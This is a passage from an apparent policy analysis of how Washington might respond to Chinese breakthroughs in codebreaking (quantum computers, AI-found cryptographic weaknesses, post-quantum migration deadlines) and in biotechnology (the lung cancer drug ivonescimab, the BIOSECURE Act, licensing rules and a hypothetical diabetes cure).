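American officials differ in how definitely they describe the harvesting. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, calls it a risk, while Federici states that China is already doing it. The public can't check, because copying traffic leaves no trace. But storage is cheap, and each country's spies are very likely keeping the other's most interesting messages.

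China could not read everything at once. At 2.7 days per key, a machine running continuously could break about 135 RSA-2048 keys a year. Elliptic-curve keys would be quicker, at up to an hour each on Londe's design with 30,000 qubits, or roughly 8,800 a year. Many internet connections use a fresh key every time, so breaking one key would expose one conversation. Federici's warning that the first country with the machine could "put at risk essentially all encrypted data" is broadly right about which public-key systems would be vulnerable, but China would have to choose its targets carefully in the early years.

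### If China announced it

If China publicly claimed that it could break common encryption, American officials could easily test the claim. They could multiply two secret primes, publish the product and ask Beijing for the factors. An ordinary computer could check the answer in a fraction of a second.

Without such a test, even a modest result can cause alarm. In October 2024 news sites reported that Chinese scientists had used a quantum computer to crack "military-grade encryption". The researchers, at Shanghai University, had used a machine from the Canadian company D-Wave that is not designed to run Shor's method. The American security specialist Schneier (2024) wrote "No, it's not true" in *No, the Chinese Have Not Broken Modern Encryption Systems*, and blamed the scare on coverage that had exaggerated a reasonable news article.

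According to a debunking article quoted in a reader's comment under that post, the researchers had factored a 50-bit number. An ordinary computer can do that in well under a second by trying every possible odd divisor, of which there are fewer than 17 million. RSA-2048 uses a 2,048-bit number. Specialists could dismiss the claim quickly because the researchers had published their work. They would have much less to examine if the evidence were an intelligence report about a secret laboratory.

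### If China kept it secret

Another reader of Schneier's blog doubted that any country able to break such encryption would say so, citing Enigma. Britain and its allies read German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine for much of the Second World War. When a decrypted message revealed a convoy's route, they often flew a plane within sight of the convoy before attacking, so that the Germans would think the plane had found it. German officers blamed their losses on spies and radar and went on using the machine. The British government kept the secret until 1974.

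American officials could make the same mistake and attribute the first signs of a Chinese codebreaking machine to ordinary espionage. If China seemed to know their negotiating position in advance, they would look for a spy, a stolen password or a badly configured server. They would usually be right to, because hackers rarely need to break the encryption itself.

China might not be able to keep the secret for long. A quantum computer of this size would need many specialists and unusual equipment. Physicists who had been publishing would stop, which can be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. China would also risk revealing the secret whenever it acted on messages it had decrypted. Other researchers might also make the same discovery.

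Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, had worked out public-key encryption by 1974. GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997, but it had the method to itself for only a few years, because American academics reinvented it and had published the main methods by 1977.

The argument about physicists going silent is weaker for China, because China already restricts data sharing and foreign collaboration in quantum research. Federici adds that private technology companies have closed their quantum laboratories, reportedly under government pressure to centralise the work, so analysts would learn little from a further drop in publications. China might well keep a breakthrough secret for a few years, long enough to do serious harm.

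Secrecy also makes it easy to exaggerate the threat. The commission assumes that China is aggressively pursuing a codebreaking machine and hiding where its best programmes are and how far they have got. That is sensible when deciding when to replace encryption, but it does not show that China is ahead. Treating the assumption as proof would repeat the Air Force's mistake over the missile gap.

### December 2026: AI finds weaknesses

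The closest thing so far to a codebreaking shock came from American companies and did not involve a quantum computer. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had independently discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These flaws are mathematical, so they have always existed and nobody can remove them by fixing a software bug. The companies told the US government first. They have not named the affected methods or explained how they found the weaknesses, and they see no immediate threat to the public.

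The government had already given a confusing warning three days earlier. The NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. It also told them to find and remove several unapproved types of encryption, including some that websites commonly use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning "quite rare" in an interview with Paoletto for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

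Outsiders had to guess how serious the problem was. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed, and in a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. The experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Both could be right. If a new method cut an attack from a billion years to a million, nobody could use it yet, but cryptographers would call it a serious weakness and expect someone to improve on it.

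British officials confirmed that there was a previously undisclosed discovery affecting encryption in use and said there was "no immediate threat", according to a Register report that Tsai quotes. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), issued its own statement on 3 December. Bitcoin, whose owners prove ownership with elliptic-curve signatures, fell to a two-year low that day.

In China, Xinhua's *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026) reported the American warning of a "major threat" to some widely used encryption. Chinese AI models had also been finding weaknesses, though in less important targets. China had published 119 proposals in September for researchers around the world to attack, as part of a competition to choose its own post-quantum standards. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) says researchers in Finland and China collected 556 security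 findings in the first two months. They credited Chinese models with a part in 63 and rated 25 of those critical. A model from Zhipu had helped with 56 of the 63. All the findings concerned experimental designs, which often fail.

The results still suggest that a Chinese laboratory might soon find what the Americans found. If Chinese models trail American ones in advanced mathematics by about four to eight months, as they do overall, then by the end of 2027 China could have models as capable as those that found the weaknesses. The lag could be longer for research this difficult, and the American companies' secrecy about their methods may also slow China down. But Chinese researchers now know that there are weaknesses to find. Anthropic and OpenAI came close to saying so when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs".

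A mathematical method would be even easier to hide than a quantum computer, since it could fit in a file and run on ordinary machines. It might also work much faster than the first codebreaking quantum computer, so China might not have to choose its targets as carefully. Its speed would depend on the method, and some mathematical attacks need more computing power than any country has.

The NSA reacted partly by trying to control further research. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agency had already made the AI companies stop some cryptographic research and proposed rules for future work. Christopher Soghoian, a security and privacy researcher, thinks these controls are unwise and will not work. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser similarly argued that week that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

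They are probably right about research meant to find weaknesses early. The companies' separate discoveries show how hard it is to keep such knowledge to one group. Restrictions on publishing a working attack are easier to defend, because they give people time to replace the old encryption. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it protects American messages but can use weaknesses in the same encryption to read foreign ones. Soghoian argues that the government's process for deciding when to reveal a flaw favours secrecy.

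### The move to post-quantum encryption

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI stated that these standards rely on different mathematics and so do not share the weaknesses the companies had found, but this doesn't prove that the new methods will last. Cryptographers trust a method after many people have tried and failed to break it, and the post-quantum methods have been tested this way less than RSA. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) therefore stresses agility, the ability to replace one encryption method with another without rebuilding the whole system.

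In 2022 President Biden set 2035 as the target for moving sensitive federal systems. Trump's June 2026 order brought the main deadlines forward, and the Pentagon published a matching strategy the next day:

| Deadline | What must change |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The NSA's rules require new equipment for national security systems to use approved post-quantum methods |
| 31 December 2030 | Civilian agencies' most important systems agree on keys by post-quantum methods; Pentagon systems must support the methods or be phased out |
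| 31 December 2031 | The same civilian systems use post-quantum signatures; all Pentagon systems use the new methods |

The order puts keys before signatures, as the harvesting problem requires. It also calls for a rule that would require many government contractors to comply by the end of 2030, which would extend the change to the private sector. But an executive order cannot appropriate money, and the Biden administration estimated that the federal change would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years. *New Executive Orders and Government Strategy Advance US Quantum Innovation*, a summary for the law firm Skadden by Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), reports that the Pentagon expects almost all military equipment, including satellites and radios, to need some change.

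Mosca's inequality shows that these deadlines leave a lot exposed. If an agency uses the old encryption in December 2030 to send information that must stay secret for 15 years, that information will be safe only if no adversary that recorded it gets a codebreaking machine, or a good enough mathematical attack, before the end of 2045. After their discoveries, Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027, and the government's deadlines for civilian agencies now look late.

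### Holding China back, and getting there first

The United States is also trying to slow China's quantum work. The Commerce Department put quantum computers and some of their components under export controls in September 2024, and since January 2025 Treasury rules have barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop quantum computers. A second order that Trump signed in June 2026 directs agencies to coordinate such restrictions with allies and expands a counterintelligence team that protects quantum research. Egan and colleagues expect closer scrutiny of foreign suppliers and staff.

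Controls on refrigerators and lasers may delay a Chinese quantum computer, but they can't stop China from using published improvements to Shor's method. They would also do nothing against an attack found by AI on ordinary computers. The November rule on renting advanced AI chips abroad matters more against that kind of attack than any quantum control.

In its 2025 annual report, the commission proposed a "Quantum First" goal for the United States to use quantum computers in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science by 2030, before China does. Federici repeats the commission's reasoning that whoever gets there first "could lock in irreversible strategic superiority".

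This is only partly true of codebreaking. The loss of old messages would be irreversible once China had read them. But the United States could protect new messages by changing its encryption, and China's machine would become less useful each year. Owning a similar machine would do little to protect American messages. Nuclear weapons can deter a nuclear attack, but reading China's messages would not stop China from reading American ones. The commission's proposal may be worthwhile for science and for American spying, but the United States would limit the damage from a Chinese success by replacing its encryption.

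Encryption standards are already splitting along national lines, even without a breakthrough. Trump's order directs the State Department to persuade other countries to adopt NIST's methods, while China is choosing its own. Beijing has reason to distrust NIST's standards, because documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that NIST approved. Companies that sell in both markets may have to support both sets of standards.

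### What Washington would do

If China could break common encryption, the United States would respond mainly by strengthening its defenses at home. Agencies and companies would rush to replace their encryption, and the most important systems would have to switch within months instead of by the 2030 and 2031 deadlines. Where new equipment was not ready, officials could take networks offline or send secret keys by courier, as they did before public-key encryption. Congress would probably fund this more readily than it funded the response to DeepSeek's R1, because every bank and hospital would need the same protection.

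If Washington learned of China's success from a spy, it would have to choose between warning Americans and protecting the source. It might also want to deceive Beijing by sending false information over channels it knew China was reading. A general warning to hurry would be a compromise, and it could look much like the NSA's advisory of 2 December. There is no reason to doubt the companies' account of what prompted that advisory, but the public would have trouble telling it apart from a warning prompted by a spy's report. Allies would too, and they might move too slowly without knowing the reason for the warning.

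The US would probably impose new restrictions on Chinese technology within weeks of an announced success. These would have limited effect on quantum research because the two countries have already cut many of their ties in that field. Washington might target Chinese companies that carry or store other people's data, to reduce what China could record. The case for new tariffs or a wider trade ban would be weaker because neither would keep messages secret.

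The US response to an earlier intelligence disaster suggests it might show some restraint. In 2015 American officials discovered that hackers had taken government personnel records on about 22 million people, including security clearance applications. They blamed China, but the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said publicly that the United States would have done the same if it could. That September Obama and Xi agreed not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, but their agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments. Relations are worse now, but governments still treat reading each other's messages as something they all do.

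Covert sabotage would be more tempting against a quantum computer than against AI, because copies of an AI model could survive it, while destroying China's only working quantum computer would remove its codebreaking ability until it built another. But the machine would be hard to find. If it used a few tens of thousands of atoms or superconducting circuits, it would need far less space and electricity than a large AI data centre, and the commission already assumes that China hides its best programmes. Sabotage would also reveal to Beijing that Washington knew about the breakthrough, and it would be useless if China had broken the encryption with a mathematical method instead.

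An open attack on a codebreaking machine would be very hard to justify while new encryption was a safer option. The risk of an attack would be highest in a crisis over Taiwan, if American commanders had not yet replaced the encryption on their radios and satellites and feared that China could read or forge their orders. They might then want to act quickly, while they still trusted their communications. The best way to reduce that risk is to replace the encryption on military systems first, long before anyone knows whether China has succeeded.

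Negotiations would probably achieve little. Inspectors could not verify that a government had stopped reading messages it had already copied, and the United States would be unwilling to give up its own similar spying. The two countries might agree not to break into systems that control nuclear weapons, since an intrusion could start a war by accident. But such a promise would be hard to check, and the dialogue that Trump and Xi set up in 2026 was about AI.

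The new encryption would stay in use after any panic ended, because nobody would switch back to methods that China could break. American counterintelligence officers would have to assume that China had copies of messages sent years before the change. Long after the panic, they would still be going through old cables to work out which agents, weapons and negotiating positions China now knew about.

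## China makes a major medical or biotechnology advance

A Chinese medical breakthrough would probably become public years before most Americans could use it. A company that wants to sell a drug must test it on hundreds of people, show doctors the results and describe the invention in patents, so the US government would have far more warning than of a codebreaking machine. But Americans would want to use the invention. The closest real case is ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug from the Chinese company Akeso, which in 2024 outperformed the world's then best-selling medicine.

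### Ivonescimab against Keytruda

That medicine was Merck's Keytruda, which blocks PD-1, a receptor on immune cells that tumours can activate to stop the cells from attacking them. Ivonescimab blocks both PD-1 and VEGF, a protein that helps tumours grow the blood vessels that feed them. Doctors already had separate drugs against each, and Akeso combined both functions in one antibody.

Medical Xpress' *Ivonescimab outperforms pembrolizumab* (2024) reported that researchers in the HARMONi-2 trial randomly assigned 398 patients at 55 Chinese centres to ivonescimab or Keytruda (pembrolizumab). The patients had untreated, advanced non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common kind of lung cancer. Their tumours carried PD-L1, the protein that activates PD-1. The median time before the cancer worsened or the patient died was 11.1 months on ivonescimab and 5.8 months on Keytruda. At any given moment,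 patients on ivonescimab had about half the risk of their cancer worsening or of dying.

A drug can slow a tumour without extending patients' lives, and it took two more years to show that ivonescimab also prolonged survival. By August 2026, 234 of the patients had died. Median survival was 30.8 months on ivonescimab and 22.6 months on Keytruda, according to The ASCO Post's *Ivonescimab Significantly Improves Overall Survival vs Pembrolizumab in PD-L1–Positive Advanced NSCLC* (2026). China had approved the drug for these patients in April 2025, before the survival figures were available.

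The trial had some limits. Treatment caused serious side effects in 29.9% of patients on ivonescimab and 21.6% on Keytruda. Among patients with PD-L1 on fewer than half of their tumour cells, the survival gain was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison was with Keytruda alone, though American doctors often combine it with chemotherapy. And every patient was in China, which matters to American regulators. Later trials filled some of these gaps:

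| Trial | Patients | Ivonescimab compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARMONi-2 | Untreated, PD-L1 on the tumour, all in China | Keytruda | 11.1 against 5.8 months before worsening; 30.8 against 22.6 months' survival |
| HARMONi-6 | Untreated, squamous type | Tislelizumab, another PD-1 drug (chemotherapy for everyone) | 27.9 against 23.7 months' survival |
| HARMONi | EGFR mutation, cancer had worsened after a targeted drug | Chemotherapy alone (ivonescimab patients also had chemotherapy) | Over two months longer before worsening; no statistically significant survival gain |
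| HARMONi-3 | Untreated, squamous type, about 60% from North America and Europe | Keytruda (chemotherapy for everyone) | 10.4 against 6.4 months before worsening; survival still unclear |

CURE's *Ivonescimab Extends Survival in Advanced Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2026) reports that the HARMONi-6 trial confirmed ivonescimab can extend lives, though the trial did not compare it with Keytruda. HARMONi-3 is the most useful trial for American doctors. In that trial, ivonescimab cut the risk of worsening or death by 30%, with a consistent benefit in Asian and non-Asian countries, according to Gardner's *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data* (2026). Most of the recorded cases of worsening or death were in Western patients, according to secwatch.observer's *Summit ivonescimab hits 10.4-month PFS vs 6.4 for pembrolizumab* (2026), a summary of a company filing. These results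 make it hard to argue that the Chinese result was peculiar to China. It is still unknown whether Western patients live longer on ivonescimab than on Keytruda.

### An American licence

An American company had bought rights to ivonescimab before the drug's success. In 2022 Summit Therapeutics, a small company based in Miami, agreed to pay Akeso up to $5 billion for the rights in the United States, Canada, Europe and Japan. Summit's share price more than doubled in a day in May 2024, when the companies announced that the drug had beaten Keytruda, and rose by more than half in September after doctors saw the full results. Merck, which makes Keytruda, had no stock market loss comparable to Nvidia's after DeepSeek released R1. People in the industry began to call ivonescimab biotechnology's "DeepSeek moment" only after R1 came out.

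Merck responded in November 2024 by paying another Chinese company, LaNova, $588 million up front for an antibody against the same two targets. In 2025 Pfizer paid 3SBio $1.25 billion up front for a similar one. China's lead in this type of drug therefore led American drug companies to do more business with China. American AI laboratories, by contrast, did not want to sell Chinese models under their own names after R1 and Kimi K3.

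The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs companies can sell in the United States, rejected ivonescimab on 15 November 2026 for the patients in the HARMONi trial. According to Summit's account, cited in Gardner's *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* (2026), the FDA said that slower tumour growth did not by itself justify the risks. An analyst in MarketWatch's *FDA declined to approve one of biotech's most closely watched cancer drugs* (2026) said the FDA had told the company beforehand that it would need to show a survival benefit. The FDA's stated reason concerned the evidence, not where the drug came from. Summit's shares fell 10% the morning after the decision, and Akeso's fell 22.1%.

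### Trials and deals

The ivonescimab deal is part of a much larger trade. *New scrutiny for China biotech deals* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Western drug companies have put tens of billions of dollars into Chinese biotechnology companies to fill gaps in their own research. In a typical licence, the Western company pays an upfront fee, more if the drug passes trials or wins approval, and a share of sales. Headline figures such as Summit's $5 billion are maximums, and a drug that fails earns its inventor much less.

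China attracts drug companies partly because drug development moves quickly there. NSCEB's *U.S. vs. China* reports that by 2024 more clinical trials were starting each year in China than in any other country, and that many American companies now first test their drugs in humans there. Reforms in the 2010s created two regulatory tracks, so doctors can run a small early study with their hospital's approval while the company prepares the larger trials that the national regulator requires. An American investor can therefore see results from a few dozen patients before deciding whether to pay for the larger trials.

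The number of trials is a rough measure of activity, since a trial of the tenth drug against a familiar target counts as much as a trial of something new. Merck and Pfizer's willingness to pay for a drug is better evidence of its quality, because they lose money if they misjudge it.

### The biotechnology commission's deadline

In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up to advise it, warned that the United States had three years to act or risk losing its lead to China. The commission expected biotechnology to have a breakthrough on the scale of ChatGPT, after which the country that came second might never catch up.

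The commission wanted at least $15 billion of federal spending over five years, a national strategy run from the White House and simpler rules for new products. It also proposed shared factories where companies could test production on a larger scale, a public fund to attract private investors and a national network of biological data for training AI. In June 2026 it compared what the two governments had done:

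| Area | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A bill to create one | Priority for 20 years, renewed in the 2026 five-year plan |
| Regulation | Several bills, and a related provision in a spending act | Two-track approval system |
| Factories | $400 million for shared facilities; three announced, none operating | Partnerships with 43 companies to build pilot plants |
| Investment | A bill to create a fund | About 1,800 state-backed funds announced by 2021 |
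| Data | Bills to collect and standardise it | Plans for a national data system |

Senator Todd Young, the commission's chairman, said in NSCEB (2026) that Congress and the administration had "moved forward" on more than half of the recommendations. That count is generous, because in three of the five areas the only American action the commission could list was bills introduced in Congress. The $400 million for factories also dated from 2023 and 2024, before the commission made its recommendations.

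The commission also accused Beijing of using the commission's own "playbook", but several of the Chinese measures predate it. China reformed drug approval in the 2010s and announced most of its investment funds by 2021. The commission was largely advising Washington to do what Beijing was already doing. Its figures for China also need care, because the total of more than $1.5 trillion for the investment funds is what they hoped to raise.

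Young warned that China would "corner the market, scale the technology, and then strangle supply chains". A Chinese cure would be the most dramatic example. Two American laws already address parts of this danger.

### The BIOSECURE Act

President Trump signed the BIOSECURE Act on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence law. Its supporters feared that Chinese companies could collect Americans' genetic data, or that American companies could come to depend on them for drug development.

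The BIOSECURE Act bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern". It also bars them from signing a contract with a business that would use such a company's equipment or services to carry out the contract, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law in the United States* (2025). The same applies to work funded by a federal grant or loan. But a contractor can still use a listed company for its other work, according to Covington's *BIOSECURE Act Moves Closer to Enactment* (2025). For example, a drug company could hire a listed Chinese manufacturer to make pills for private customers and a different one to fill a US Army order.

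A 2024 bill named five companies, including the gene-sequencing firm BGI and the contract manufacturer WuXi AppTec. The final BIOSECURE Act names none, as Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026) points out, and leaves the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to decide which companies to list. Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act becomes law* (2026) describes three ways a company can be listed. OMB must list any biotechnology company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (the 1260H list), which already included BGI and its affiliate MGI when the Act passed. It can also list other companies that answer to a foreign adversary and pose a security risk, and related companies such as subsidiaries.

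OMB has until 18 December 2026 to publish the first list, according to Mondaq's *BIOSECURE Act*. It then has 180 days to write guidance, and officials have another year to change the federal contracting rules. The bans start 60 to 90 days after that, according to Fox Rothschild's *New BIOSECURE Act Targets Foreign-Linked Biotech*. If each step took the full time allowed, the first bans would take effect in August 2028. Existing contracts would have five more years, unless they involved a company on the Pentagon's list.

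The slow timetable gives companies time to find other suppliers without interrupting trials. But the Act would be little help in a sudden crisis, and it would not keep a Chinese cure out of the United States. It does not apply to payments by Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, according to HLC's *BIOSECURE Act enacted to restrict U.S. transactions with "companies of concern"*, so Medicare could pay for a drug from a listed company. Veterans' hospitals, which buy medicines through federal contracts, might have more trouble buying it.

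The government can move faster under other laws. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned imports from BGI Genomics, MGI Tech and a third BGI company over links to forced labour in Xinjiang, as the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Bans Imports From Three Chinese Genomic Companies* (2026) announced. (That department used a list under a forced-labour law, which is separate from the Commerce Department's Entity List.)

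### Investment rules and the exception for licences

On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed adding biotechnology to the technologies in which it can restrict American investment in China. Congress had passed the underlying law, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, in December 2025. The proposal covers almost every type of medicine, from ordinary pills to gene therapies, as well as brain-computer interfaces and manufacturing equipment. Americans would have to report some deals, and the Treasury could forbid others.

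The proposal lists share purchases, some loans and joint ventures, but does not mention licences. Barrie (2026), in *US targets Chinese biotech investment, but licensing deals remain exempt*, notes that the proposal would cover the popular "NewCo" model, in which investors set up a new company outside China to develop a Chinese drug and the Chinese inventor takes a stake. A plain licence, like Summit's, would probably be unaffected. Chris Meekins, an analyst at Raymond James, told Owens and Bettelheim that licensing would be "largely OK".

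Some senators want to close that gap. In August 2026 Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would subject licences, joint ventures and share purchases involving certain Chinese companies to Treasury review. The Treasury would have a year to write the rules and would consult health, defence and intelligence officials (Bergeson, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent “Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China”*). The October proposal covers investment, as the senators wanted, but not licences, so restricting them would take a new law or a stricter final rule.

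The exception has a security drawback, because Akeso can spend a licence fee on its next drug just as easily as money from an American shareholder. But a licence gives an American company the right to develop and sell the drug in the United States, whereas a shareholder in Akeso gets only a claim on its profits. If officials are worried about depending on China for medicine, licences should be the last deals they block.

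### A Chinese cure for diabetes

Suppose a Chinese company announces that it can cure type 2 diabetes, which more than 30 million Americans have. Whoever owned the American rights would strongly influence what happened next. Patents apply country by country, and the inventor might have licensed the American patent years earlier, before anyone knew how well the treatment worked. Summit, for example, signed its deal almost two years before doctors saw the HARMONi-2 results. If nobody had bought the rights before the announcement, they would then be extremely expensive, and both governments would want a say in the sale.

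Whoever owned the rights would still need to know how to make the drug. If the cure were a simple pill, American or Indian chemists could probably use the patent to work out how to make it within months. An antibody like ivonescimab is much harder to copy, because manufacturers produce it in living cells, and small changes in the process can alter the product. Without the inventor's cells and instructions, a competitor might need years. A treatment made from each patient's own cells would depend even more on the Chinese company's unpublished knowledge.

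The US government could override the patent if necessary, because federal law lets it use any American patent without the owner's permission as long as it pays reasonable compensation. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary threatened to buy copies of the antibiotic Cipro despite Bayer's patent, and Bayer cut its price by almost half. This would work well for a pill but much less well for a cell therapy, because the US would also need the manufacturing methods and couldn't force a company in Shanghai to explain them.

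### What the FDA would want

The FDA can accept foreign trials if the results apply to American patients and its inspectors can check the data. In 2022 it declined to approve sintilimab, a cancer drug from the Chinese company Innovent and its American partner Eli Lilly, because the main trial had taken place only in China. A cure would have a better chance of approval, because a very large effect is easy to see in a small trial.

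A small American trial might be enough to confirm that the Chinese treatment worked if its effect were large. If 5% of patients recovered without the treatment and 80% with it, researchers running a trial with 20 people in each group would expect one recovery in the untreated group and 16 in the treated group. Chance could not plausibly explain that difference. Summit, by contrast, needed hundreds of patients to show that ivonescimab delayed the progression of cancer by a few months.

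Establishing the drug's safety would take longer. If 300 people had taken it without serious harm, the true risk of serious harm could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, it would seriously harm 300,000 of 30 million patients. The FDA would probably want a trial with thousands of patients, some of them American, and several years of follow-up to see whether the cure lasted. It could allow earlier use by people with severe complications, for whom waiting would be more dangerous.

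Inspectors would also have to visit the Chinese factories. Pandemic travel restrictions in China delayed one such inspection and held up the FDA's approval of another Chinese cancer drug, toripalimab, until October 2023. In a diplomatic crisis, Beijing could cause a similar delay by refusing visas, without announcing an embargo. A cell therapy would face another obstacle, because in June 2025 the FDA said it would stop new trials that sent Americans' cells to China for genetic engineering.

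All this time, patients would know that the cure existed. Some would fly to China for it. Others would ask members of Congress why the FDA was keeping it from them, and few would be satisfied with an explanation about statistical confidence.

### If Beijing withheld it

China has the legal and political means to withhold a cure. Its Export Control Law of 2020 lets the government restrict goods, technology and services on national security grounds, and in 2023 Beijing banned the export of some gene-editing techniques for use in humans. It has also shown that it will use its control of a supply in a dispute with Washington, as it did with rare earths.

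China would probably withhold a treatment for a less hostile reason first, to supply its own patients. It has more than 100 million people with diabetes, and if supplies were short, its government would be under heavy pressure to treat them before selling any to Americans. India halted most exports of Covid vaccines in spring 2021 for this reason, during a severe outbreak. US officials might find it hard to tell whether China was facing a real shortage or making a threat.

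A very effective drug that patients had to take for life would give Beijing more leverage over the United States than a cure would. Suppose three million Americans started treatment each year for five years. If a single course cured them, those 15 million people would no longer depend on China for treatment, and a year-long embargo would delay treatment for the next three million. If they had to keep taking the drug, all 15 million would be at risk once stocks ran out. A cure would also be easier to stockpile, since a year's reserve would be three million courses instead of continuous supplies for 15 million people.

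Withholding the cure would cost China money, but possibly not enough to deter it. If each course sold for $10,000, annual American sales would be $30 billion. A Chinese inventor with a 15% royalty would lose $4.5 billion a year, and its American partner would lose more. That loss might discourage Beijing from withholding the cure in an ordinary tariff dispute, but it would be a minor expense in a war over Taiwan.

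The damage to Chinese biotechnology would be more serious. After one embargo, no Western company would sign a licence unless it could make the drug outside China, and many would look for other partners. Washington would override the patent, and other governments might help produce copies for fear of being next. Beijing would also be letting sick people suffer to win an argument, which would be hard to defend to countries it wanted as friends. And the threat would weaken over time, because American companies would use the months of an embargo to build their own production.

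A licence that included production in the United States would remove most of the danger in advance. Beijing could order the Chinese company to cancel the contract, but it could not close a factory in North Carolina, and an American court would be unlikely to close it for Beijing.

An embargo on older medicines might be a more practical threat than withholding a new cure, because Americans could go without a cure they have never had, at least for a while. China makes many of the ingredients for common antibiotics, and hospitals could not wait years for a replacement.

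### Weapons, soldiers and factories

Different rules would apply to a Chinese advance with military uses. The biotechnology commission believes that China wants to be the first to build biotechnology into its armed forces, and that private research could also strengthen them. The Treasury cites biological weapons and brain-computer interfaces for surveillance among its reasons for restricting investment. China could also keep such an advance secret, since its army would not need FDA approval or foreign customers.

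Suppose American intelligence reported that Chinese scientists could protect soldiers against a disease for which nobody else had a vaccine. The research might be purely defensive, but a country planning to attack with the disease would also want to protect its own troops. Both countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but has no system of inspections. American officials would have to judge China's intentions from limited evidence, as they did with Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. They would probably cut research ties with China quickly, and would face little opposition from patients or insurers.

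Some inventions would fall into both categories. A brain implant that lets a paralysed person use a computer could also be a step towards military or surveillance equipment. Banning it would deprive American patients of a valuable device, but the maker might gain access to data from their brains if it were allowed. A sensible rule might permit the implant but require it to store data in the United States.

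An industrial advance would be a slower shock. China might engineer microbes that make plastics, fuels or drug ingredients more cheaply than a chemical plant can. In 2023 Beijing began to reward companies for making products from 32 widely useful molecules. American scientists could probably copy an engineered microbe, but they would also need large fermentation tanks and people who knew how to run them. The United States might lose part of its chemical industry this way over ten years, without any single event that would make Congress act.

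Members of Congress are already trying to keep Chinese components out of weapons. *House Bills Targeting Chinese Technology in U.S. Defense Systems Would Address Biotechnology* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that Representative Sheri Biggs introduced three bills on China's dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses) on 22 October 2026. It would be far easier to keep a Chinese enzyme out of a missile factory than to keep a Chinese cure out of a hospital, because the Pentagon chooses its own suppliers and can pay more to buy from a domestic one.

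### Security or access

The case for separation is that a country should not rely on a rival for something its citizens need to live. China might never cut off the supply, but an American president in a crisis over Taiwan would have to consider the possibility. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that Americans' medicines should be "researched, developed, and made in America" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). He also worried that American companies were strengthening China's industry while American laboratories stood empty. That problem would remain even if Beijing were a reliable supplier, because profits from one cure would pay for research on the next.

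Demand would push in the other direction. If treating a patient's diabetes cost an insurer $8,000 a year, a $10,000 cure would pay for itself in 15 months. Employers and Medicare would make the same calculation. Patients' groups would campaign for approval, and the American licence holder would pay lobbyists to help them. Businesses opposed a ban on Chinese AI models to save money on software, and they would have many more allies in opposing a ban on a cure.

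The Treasury's proposal acknowledges that restrictions could themselves harm national security if they created "significant public health risks" or damaged American companies. John Crowley, who leads the industry's main trade association, said more bluntly, "We cannot restrict our way to success." The association's members profit from Chinese deals, but so far American policy has mostly been consistent with his view. Officials have restricted Chinese sequencing machines and investment, while American companies can still license Chinese drugs.

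The United States would almost certainly allow access to the cure if it worked and nothing else did. No president would want to deny treatment to 30 million sick voters to reduce royalty payments to China. An American company could avoid dependence on Chinese factories by making the cure under licence. It would pay the Chinese inventor and could keep producing the cure if relations broke down. The two countries would then have closer financial ties but depend less on each other for physical goods, which some supporters of separation might accept.

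Washington would probably also spend more on its own biotechnology, since the commission has already drafted the plans, and the FDA would be under pressure to approve treatments faster. The US government would keep restricting Chinese access to American genetic data. Sabotage would make no sense if the US wanted the product, and theft would be attractive only if the Chinese company refused to sell. Talks could cover inspections, supplies and sharing trial data, and both governments could present an agreement as a success.

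The new spending might fade once Americans had the cure, as political interest often does after an emergency. Restrictions would be more likely to last, because companies would already have moved their work to other suppliers.

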